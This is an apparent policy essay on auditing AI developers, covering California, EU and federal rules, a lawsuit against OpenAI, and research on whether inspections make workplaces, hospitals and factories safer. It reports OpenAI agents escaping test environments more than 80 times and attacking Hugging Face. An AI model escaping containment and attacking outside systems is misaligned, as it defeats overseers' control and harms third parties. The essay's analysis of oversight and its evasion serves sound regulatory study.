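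In September 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors, neither of which requires anyone to use one. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations, private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to publish the criteria. No developer has to engage such a body, according to the enacted text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A company that engages one may pay it at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

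From January 2029, the other law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register before they can sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Reports must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, where the audit covers them, and describe any material gaps in the auditor's access. This would help readers see what a clean report left out, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company.

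Registered auditors may not assess their own work or take on a client if another business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. If Accenture wanted to audit Anthropic, it would have to consider whether the two companies' joint business group falls under this rule. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators weakened this restriction. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as that work ends.

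An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a complete defence in some injury cases if an approved body had certified the model. Legislators replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut, and later dropped that too. In the final text, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The presumption would have written into law the deference that Edelman and her colleagues found among judges in discrimination cases. The final text still lets a judge defer to an audit, but doesn't require the judge to presume that an audited developer took reasonable care.

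### Europe and the White House Accord

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public safety, whatever the companies themselves have promised. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

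A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk and gives the AI Office a report on each covered model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified people. The company reviews whether it is following the framework and whether the framework is adequate, and sends the results to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

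European companies and their foreign competitors still write much of the rules they must follow, but an official can reject what they write as inadequate. This goes further than the American state laws. How much it achieves will depend on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a company's reasoning, which American meat inspectors struggled to do with food safety plans.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, so nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. A company could still get into legal trouble if it falsely told the public that an auditor was checking its controls, because ordinary consumer law prohibits deceptive claims.

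The table compares these rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Who checks | What they check | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The attorney general, if a problem comes to light | Whether the company follows its framework and describes its safety truthfully | The public sees the framework, and the state receives incident reports and risk summaries | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
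| California SB 813 | A designated private body, if the company hires one | The risks of an AI system | The company, while the state gets yearly reports on the body's methods | None for the company, and loss of designation for the body | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor, if the company hires one | Controls needed to comply with state law | The company | None for the company, and removal from the register for the auditor | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |
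| New York RAISE Act | A state office and the attorney general | The framework, incident reports and the truth of safety statements | The public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor every year, with enforcement by the attorney general | Compliance with the law | The company and, under the publication rules, the public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
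| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office, and outside evaluators under the code | Whether the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | Mainly the AI Office, with some published summaries | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| White House Accord | An external auditor | The company's internal controls | Nobody has a legal right to see it | None | Signed September 2026 |

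### What the penalties can deter

The developer in the earlier deterrence example gains $200 million from a violation and has a 50% chance of paying the full penalty, so only a penalty above $400 million will deter it. At California's cap per violation, the state would have to prove more than 400 separate violations to exceed that sum.

If the same developer has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million. The expected penalty is then $300 million, which exceeds the gain. This assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum, which it may be reluctant to do. But a cap that rises with turnover can at least deter the largest companies, whereas a fixed cap deters them less as they grow.

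The American caps are better suited to deterring smaller violations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit deep enough for a compliance review costs $1 million or more. A company that skipped its first Illinois audit might save $1 million and would be fined at most $1 million, so it would lose nothing overall even if it was certain to be caught. The next year the cap rises to $3 million, and the audit costs less than the expected fine if the chance of a full fine is above one in three. That chance should be high because a missing audit is easy to notice, though it is much harder to notice that an auditor asked too few questions.

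### What Congress might change

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but its members have proposed several. In June 2026, House members released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and would stop states for three years from enforcing laws on AI development. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze.

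On 23 July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could cost a company far more than a $3 million fine, and the Secretary would not have to show that the company had broken its own framework.

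As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

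Under the original version, a weak federal audit could have prevented a state from requiring a better one, while under the revision companies might have to satisfy several audit laws at once, which Schruers objects to. Any bill that hasn't passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. None of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

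### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research had investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. The suit relies on two laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community.

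In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments they could not escape. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

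To win on the deception claim, the state has to show that the assurances were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI intended to mislead them. A breach of an internal policy is not in itself illegal, so it matters here mainly as evidence that the public assurances were untrue. But a breach of the published framework would itself violate SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their frameworks.

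The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor.

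SB 53 would not necessarily have revealed the missing incidents. The law requires companies to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company may not have to report an agent that escapes a test but hurts nobody.

Bonta's office obtained the larger figure during an investigation in which it served OpenAI with subpoenas, legal orders to provide evidence. An embedded evaluator has no such power. But the state also alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. So even an investigator with a legal right to evidence may have to argue with the company over what it must hand over.

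The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That sum is small, but a court may find many violations. In an earlier case about surgical mesh, California courts imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million in total. To reach the $400 million penalty needed to deter the developer in the example above, a court would have to find 160,000 violations at $2,500 each.

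A court order requiring particular tests or monitoring could affect OpenAI's safety practices more than having to pay money would, because OpenAI would have to follow rules it hadn't written and couldn't revise alone. But judges rarely know much about containing AI agents, so the parties and their experts would probably shape the details.

OpenAI objects that it is being singled out. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit concerns "a challenge that has been identified by every major AI lab". He said that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident, and that it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general's office. If other companies' agents also escape, that may show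 that containing them is hard, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI told the public its test environments were secure. No court has ruled on either claim.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason not to make it, even if it intends to comply. Suppose a developer expects $1 million in goodwill from promising that staff will review every security alarm within an hour. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will miss an alarm, leading to a lawsuit that costs $20 million. The expected cost is $2 million, so the company would do better to promise only that staff will review alarms "promptly".

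The company could also make the promise easier to keep. If spending $500,000 on a night shift reduces the chance of a costly failure to 2%, the expected legal cost falls to $400,000 and the total cost is $900,000, which is less than the goodwill is worth. The same liability can therefore lead to a vaguer promise or better monitoring, depending on how much it costs to keep the promise.

There is little direct evidence of which response AI companies choose. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause soon after SB 53 made frameworks binding, and a lawyer might well have advised doing so. But the company gave other reasons, and the timing alone can't show that liability influenced the decision. Whatever happens in court, OpenAI's lawyers will presumably review its future statements about secure testing more carefully.

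Securities law offers a rough comparison. In 1995 Congress protected American companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson later found that technology and drug companies published more forecasts after the change, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had stopped some of them from publishing. But earnings forecasts differ from safety promises, and investors can judge them within months.

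Framework laws limit this effect by requiring companies to publish something. In California, a large developer has to address each required subject, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a company that tried to keep its word. But the company can still write a framework that would be hard to violate. Legislators could prevent this by setting minimum content, such as which dangers a company must test for before release, but that would fix rules in law for a technology that changes every few months.

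Another approach is to make companies liable for harm regardless of what they promised. California's nuisance claim works this way, because the state could in principle win it even if OpenAI had said nothing about its safeguards. If a company has to pay for the damage when its agents escape, removing a commitment from its framework will do little to reduce its liability. Detailed promises could even help the company in court if it kept them, because its records would be evidence that it had taken care.

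## Whether inspection makes organisations safer

Inspectors tend to go where accidents have happened, so the workplaces they visit often have more injuries than the ones they don't. Simply comparing the two groups might therefore make it look as if inspections cause injuries.

Comparing a workplace with its own past can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a factory averages five injuries a year but has nine in one unlucky year, which prompts an inspection. The next year it has five again. The inspection seems to have prevented four injuries, even if nothing at the factory changed and the number only returned to its average, an effect called regression to the mean.

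Injury rates at workplaces with poor safety records can fall sharply even when most of them receive no planned inspection. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) studied American workplaces that reported their injuries to the government, counting cases serious enough to keep someone off work or change their duties. In the study's 2017 draft, the workplaces with the worst records averaged 19.1 such cases per 100 full-time workers. Four years later they averaged 9.5, although only about 30% had received a planned inspection in the meantime.

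To measure what inspectors achieve, researchers therefore need workplaces that were inspected for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were.

### The Californian lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others.

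The researchers did not have the list Cal/OSHA had drawn the names from, so they built their own comparison group. For each inspected firm, they looked for one in the same industry and part of the state that had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. If several firms qualified, they took the one closest in size.

The study used workers' compensation claims to count injuries, because an inspection can change a firm's own injury log without changing the number of injuries. In testimony to Congress with the same title as the study, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often find incomplete logs and order firms to record more. In the late 1980s the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

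Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence interval for injuries runs from about 2% to 18%, so the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period Levine and his colleagues studied.

They found no sign that inspections led to job losses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment, payroll, credit ratings and sales did not change significantly either, though sales vary so much between firms that the researchers could not rule out a fall of about 8%.

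The Department of Labor's review of the study rates its evidence of cause and effect as moderate, because the researchers did not choose the comparison firms at random. The comparison group might also include firms that Cal/OSHA had selected for inspection but inspectors had skipped. However, the two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

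The sample also contained only single-site firms in dangerous Californian industries, with an average of 34 employees. Levine and his colleagues did not study inspections that followed a complaint or a serious accident, and they could not measure how the threat of a visit affects firms that inspectors never reach. If that threat made the comparison firms safer too, the study understates the value of having inspectors at all.

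### A larger lottery and a cutoff

The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), randomised inspections on a larger scale. From 1999 to 2014, its Site-Specific Targeting programme listed workplaces with high injury rates. Most local offices could not inspect every workplace on their lists, so each office entered the number it could inspect, and OSHA's software selected that many at random.

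Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. This is almost the same as the Californian figure, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the same three researchers did both studies, and an earlier analysis of the federal lottery gave a smaller number.

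That analysis followed a plan the researchers had published in advance, so they could not choose the method that gave the best result. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces. Those randomly selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries involving days away from work in the year they were selected and the following three. Inspectors visited only about 80% of them, which implies a reduction of about 4% at the workplaces they visited. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time, slightly above the 5% that researchers usually accept.

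Within the next three years, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had not been drawn. Those visits made the two groups more alike and so hid part of the effect. A crude correction is to divide the 3% by the difference in inspection rates, 56 percentage points, which gives a reduction of about 5%. The remaining gap between 5% and the published 9% presumably comes from the longer period and how the researchers modelled the timing of visits.

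Li and Singleton studied the same programme differently, by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for OSHA's main inspection list. In a given year, a workplace with 15.1 serious cases per 100 workers could be on the list while one with 14.9 was not. Two such workplaces are about equally dangerous, so a sudden difference in later injury rates at the cutoff is probably due to the inspections.

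Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by only 22.7 percentage points, because OSHA did not visit every workplace on the list and inspected some that were below the cutoff. Li and Singleton therefore divided the drop in injuries at the cutoff by 0.227 to estimate the effect of an inspection. For example, a drop of about 0.36 cases per 100 workers implies that each inspection prevented about 1.6 cases per 100 workers, roughly 20% of the rate of eight near the cutoff.

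The improvement appeared in the calendar year after the inspections but was not detectable in later years. Li and Singleton also found no significant fall in the total number of recorded cases. One explanation they suggest is that some injuries became less severe, so that workers who would have needed lighter duties needed only medical treatment.

*Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016), which OSHA and the Department of Labor commissioned, found no significant effect. The researchers used both a randomised trial of 2,520 worksites and a comparison of worksites just above and below the cutoffs. But they could rule out only a fall in injury rates of more than 40%, while earlier research had led them to expect a fall of about 3%.

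### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement may arise only because the estimates are imprecise. An effect of 5% or 10% is consistent with both the Californian study and Peto and colleagues' failure to find an effect. When Li and Singleton restricted their own data to 2007, the year Peto and colleagues used for their cutoff comparison, they also found a small and insignificant effect.

Penalties may explain more of the effect of inspections on injuries. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without them do not. In Li and Singleton's data, about seven in ten of the extra inspections led to a penalty. If the others achieved nothing, the average effect would understate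 the effect of a penalty. However, inspectors do not penalise sites at random, which weakens the comparison between inspections with and without penalties. A site with many violations has more to fix, and might improve more after a visit whether or not the inspector fined it.

The effect of inspection also depends on the type of workplace. Li and Singleton found the clearest effects in manufacturing and little sign of any in health services. Almost all of the most frequently cited violations in their data were typical of factories. An inspector can order a factory to put a guard on a saw. But many injuries in nursing homes happen when staff lift patients, and OSHA has had no specific rule on lifting since Congress repealed its ergonomics standard in 2001. Even perfect enforcement of the existing rules would therefore prevent few of these injuries.

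### What the firm gets out of it

Expected fines are too small to easily explain why inspections work as well as they do. OSHA and its state counterparts visit fewer than 1% of workplaces a year, and the average fine is about $5,000. The expected fine for a violation is therefore less than $50 a year, even if a visit is sure to uncover it.

Injuries also cost a firm money. The firms in the Californian study averaged about $25,000 a year in compensation costs, so a 26% reduction is worth about $6,600 a year to them and their insurers. If a manager has overlooked a hazard that is cheap to fix, an inspector can help by pointing it out. The cost of injuries to firms may also explain why random inspections reduced injuries in California but barely changed pollution in Gujarat, since a factory's smoke mostly harms other people.

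Watson's working paper *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (2025) gives some support to this idea. Watson compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Plants with fines below $100 per worker went on to employ about 5% more people than the unfined plants and were about half as likely to close. Plants with higher fines employed about 1% fewer people than the unfined plants and were 70% more likely to close.

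Watson explains this with two chemicals common in construction. Employers can often protect workers from lead by laundering contaminated clothes, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires expensive air filtration and monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. Enforcing the lead rule may save the firm money, but enforcing the solvent rule probably won't.

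These results qualify the Californian finding of no detectable job loss, because an average near zero can result from gains at some firms offsetting losses at others. But the plants in Watson's study were not fined at random, and one with many serious violations may have been badly run and heading for closure anyway.

In other industries, the commitments that are most dangerous to break probably resemble the solvent rule. For example, an AI developer that delays a release to test its safeguards loses revenue, while the harm it may prevent would mostly fall on others. An assessor can tell the developer where it falls short, but this doesn't give it the financial reason to act that a firm with high compensation costs already has.

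### Publicity and the plants next door

An inspection can also affect workplaces the inspector never enters, if their managers hear about it. In April 2009 OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a press release describing its missing guardrails and makeshift wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

The following month OSHA standardised the practice. It would issue a press release when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others. It did not tell the public about the cutoffs. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could therefore compare what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff.

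After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In a 2017 draft, the estimate was 40 or more. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the details of the analysis, but even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

In the draft, Johnson also looked at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of the one in the news. They improved where unions were strong, even if they had no union themselves, but showed no improvement where unions were weak. Managers apparently worried more about workers quitting, organising or demanding higher pay than about customers. In an article about the research, the American Economic Association notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers might make press releases less effective.

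Studies that compare inspected workplaces with their neighbours will miss this benefit, since the neighbours may have improved too. Publicity also has to reach people who can act on it. A bad audit result that only the audited company sees, as California's AB 1405 allows, will not warn its competitors.

### Where the next inspection would do most good

OSHA chose workplaces for its lists by their past injury rates, but a bad record does not always mean that an inspector can do much good. Suppose one factory will have 20 injuries next year and an inspection would prevent one, while another will have 12 and an inspection would prevent three. An inspector with time for only one visit should go to the second factory, although the first is more dangerous.

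Johnson, Levine and Toffel used machine learning to estimate how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), translates this into up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, without a larger inspection budget.

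The researchers chose their method with hindsight, so they also checked whether it would have worked at the time. According to their online appendix, they trained the models on workplaces listed from 2001 to 2006 and used them to choose among those listed from 2007 to 2010. The benefits were similar. Predicting injuries, the simpler approach, worked about as well in this test as predicting the effect of an inspection, and a regulator would find it much easier to explain.

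Managers who cannot see why the software chose them for inspection may think the process is unfair. They might also learn which figures lead to inspections and report those figures differently. Some random visits would help OSHA catch this.

All these methods still rely on data about injuries that have already happened, but at an oil refinery or a chemical plant, the harm can come all at once. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate misses firms whose working conditions "have not yet caused grave harm".

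### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The instruments did not show how high the level had risen. The liquid overflowed into a vent stack open to the air, then spread across the ground as vapour and caught fire. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers close to the unit.

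Personal injury figures at BP's refinery had been improving. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, concluded in 2007 that the very low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety, the containment and control of dangerous substances. Other evidence suggested that process safety was poor, including three deaths at the site in 2004 alone and a history of hazardous leaks.

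Injury rates mostly reflect frequent accidents such as falls, cuts and strained backs. A company can reduce these with handrails, gloves and training without repairing a faulty level gauge on a tower. The rate can even distract managers from such faults if their bonuses depend on it and nobody measures the condition of the equipment. It may also omit contractors' workers, whose injuries usually go in the contractor's own log.

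The board found that OSHA, like BP, had not recognised how likely a catastrophe was at the refinery, although it had inspected the site several times, mainly after deaths. It also found that OSHA's national focus on workplaces with high injury rates had reduced its attention to rare disasters. A refinery with few minor injuries would not reach the top of a list like the Site-Specific Targeting programme's, however dangerous its equipment. In 2007 OSHA began a separate national programme to inspect process safety at refineries.

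The evidence from California and the federal lottery is therefore of little use for judging whether inspections prevent explosions. An inspector who reduces falls by 9% may have no effect on the chance that a tower overflows. Researchers could not easily find out by repeating the Californian study with refineries.

Suppose each plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year and inspection halves it. Researchers follow 409 inspected plants and 409 uninspected plants for five years. They should expect about one explosion in the inspected group and two in the other. But the inspected group has a 39% chance of having at least as many explosions as the uninspected group.

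Researchers can get around this by measuring events that happen more often and may lead to a disaster. At a refinery these include small leaks, alarms that staff ignore, and safety valves that fail when tested. Since 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade body, has published a standard for counting such events. If inspections reduced leaks, that would be better evidence that they prevent explosions than if they reduced minor injuries such as cut fingers. But it would still depend on small and large leaks having the same causes.

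### Measuring the effect on AI developers

At least one study, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), has measured how AI companies responded to an outside audit. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for these women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points.

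Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the original audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and one from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5%. This suggests that public criticism made the three companies in the original audit improve faster. But nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in the same way before, so they may have been improving too.

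This problem was also fairly easy for outsiders to audit. They could use the products without special permission and publish a simple error rate, which the companies could reduce by improving one product. A review of whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework has few of these advantages.

Anthropic and OpenAI appointed their first embedded evaluators only in autumn 2026, so it is too early to know whether these arrangements make either company safer. Comparing whole companies won't reveal much even in several years, because there are only about a dozen frontier developers. Peto and colleagues couldn't have detected a 30% fall in injuries even with 2,520 worksites.

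A company could give researchers a larger sample by randomly choosing which of its training runs receive a full outside review. The researchers could compare how often staff skipped a required test or left a security alarm unanswered in reviewed and unreviewed runs. Staff might carry good habits from a reviewed run to an unreviewed one, which would make the review look less useful than it was. The researchers would also need equally complete records for both groups, which earlier comparisons of injury logs lacked.

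Without a comparison of this kind, any improvement will be hard to interpret. OpenAI announced its assessors four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when it already had strong reasons to tighten its controls. If fewer agents escape in 2027, the assessors may have helped, or OpenAI might have made the same changes without them.

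## How organisations satisfy the inspector without becoming safer

An organisation can satisfy an inspector without becoming safer. Staff may follow the rules only during the visit, or managers may rig the test. The organisation may produce the right documents without doing the work they describe, or neglect duties that nobody checks. It may also decide that the rule does not apply to it. Inspectors need different defences against these responses. For example, a surprise visit will not reveal that a safety report rests on a false assumption.

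### Cleaner air every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether each county meets the legal limits on fine particles in the air. Most of these monitors draw air through a filter, which someone has to collect and send to a laboratory. A site costs about $41,000 a year to run if it samples every day but $21,000 if it samples one day in six, so the EPA allows many sites to sample every sixth day. It publishes the following year's sampling dates in advance.

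Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings taken every morning to compare the one day in six when pollution was monitored on the ground with the five days when it was not. From 2001 to 2013, the air around 1,193 monitoring sites held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's reading for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and close to zero when its air had recently been clean.

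A six-day cycle in which pollution drops on sampling days is hard to explain innocently. Weekends cannot explain it, because the sampling day moves through the week. Zou found no such drop around sites that sampled every day, or around monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a one-in-six-day site closed, the drop disappeared because pollution rose on what would have been the sampling days. Polluters therefore seem to have been cutting emissions on sampling days rather than shifting them to the other five.

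Who cut back is less clear. A county that breaks the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads, so local officials have a strong reason to want clean samples. They can also issue warnings asking the public to drive less and save energy. These warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on a sampling day, which accounts for roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants usually run well below capacity and can more easily put off a day's work. But the satellite data cannot show whether anyone in local government asked a factory to cut back.

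Some local governments may have avoided recording bad air by not monitoring it when they expected high pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when officials forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

Sampling on random days is the obvious remedy, but Zou points out that this is awkward when people have to visit the site to change a filter, and that officials might leak the secret dates to polluters. Sampling more often may work nearly as well. Around sites that sampled one day in three, the gap in pollution between sampled and unsampled days was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Continuous monitors would leave no day unsampled, provided that nobody can switch them off when high pollution is forecast.

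### A good week in hospital

Patients may also be safer while inspectors are in the building. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends teams without warning every 18 to 36 months. They stay for about a week and watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during unannounced inspections with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. They used records from 2008 to 2012 for patients at 1,984 hospitals who were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between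 patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

If inspections caused the difference, they prevented about 290 deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks. If the hospitals had done as well in the six surrounding weeks, about 1,750 more people would have survived.

Hospitals admitted similar numbers of similar patients in both periods, so they are unlikely to have produced this result by turning away the sickest. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. When Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real drop in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the drops from the shuffled dates. Still, the effect is small, and AcademyHealth, an organisation for health services researchers, cautions that nobody has observed how it came about.

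The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were simply more attentive during inspections. Better performance on the inspectors' checklist probably doesn't explain the result. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's Harvard Medical School article on the study, reports that infections picked up in hospital did not fall during the visits, and most other safety measures did not improve. If greater attention was the cause, care really did improve, but the hospitals did not keep up the improvement after the inspectors left.

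Direct observation can also give inspectors too favourable a picture. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared the records of open and covert observers using the same method. Compliance with hand-washing rules was 24 percentage points higher when staff knew that someone was watching.

Nursing homes adjust their care over the months between inspections. Inspectors arrive unannounced, but they must come at least every 15 months and usually return after about a year. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes were almost never inspected again within about 35 weeks of a visit. During this period, homes provided less staff time and care, and more of their patients died. Staff time and care increased, and deaths fell, as the next visit approached. Tests of patients' characteristics suggest that changes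 in who lived there do not explain the pattern.

Gandhi and colleagues use a model based on these patterns to estimate that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. Making the timing unpredictable, without adding visits, would save about 10% more. However, the regulator's information would be slightly older, because some homes would by chance go a long time between visits. These results come from simulations, and no regulator has yet tried the change on this scale.

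Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes add staff and admit fewer people during an inspection, then reverse nearly all of these changes as soon as it ends. The inspectors' ratings still predicted which homes were better. If inspection raises every home's score by ten points, the scores are too high but the ranking is still correct. A family can use that ranking to choose between two homes, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether either is safe.

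Surprise works best when it covers the whole period between visits. More surprise would help little in the hospitals, where staff know within an hour that inspectors have arrived. Inspectors there would need to observe covertly or use records from weeks when nobody was visiting. Similarly, if an AI company and its assessor agree in advance which periods will be examined, staff can be careful in those weeks. The assessor should therefore choose some of the periods afterwards, from records the company had to keep anyway.

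### The car that recognised its test

Some Volkswagen diesel cars could detect an emissions test, so the company's engineers did not need to know when one was coming. American regulators test exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. They publish the pattern so that every manufacturer faces the same test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen equipped these cars with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during testing. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

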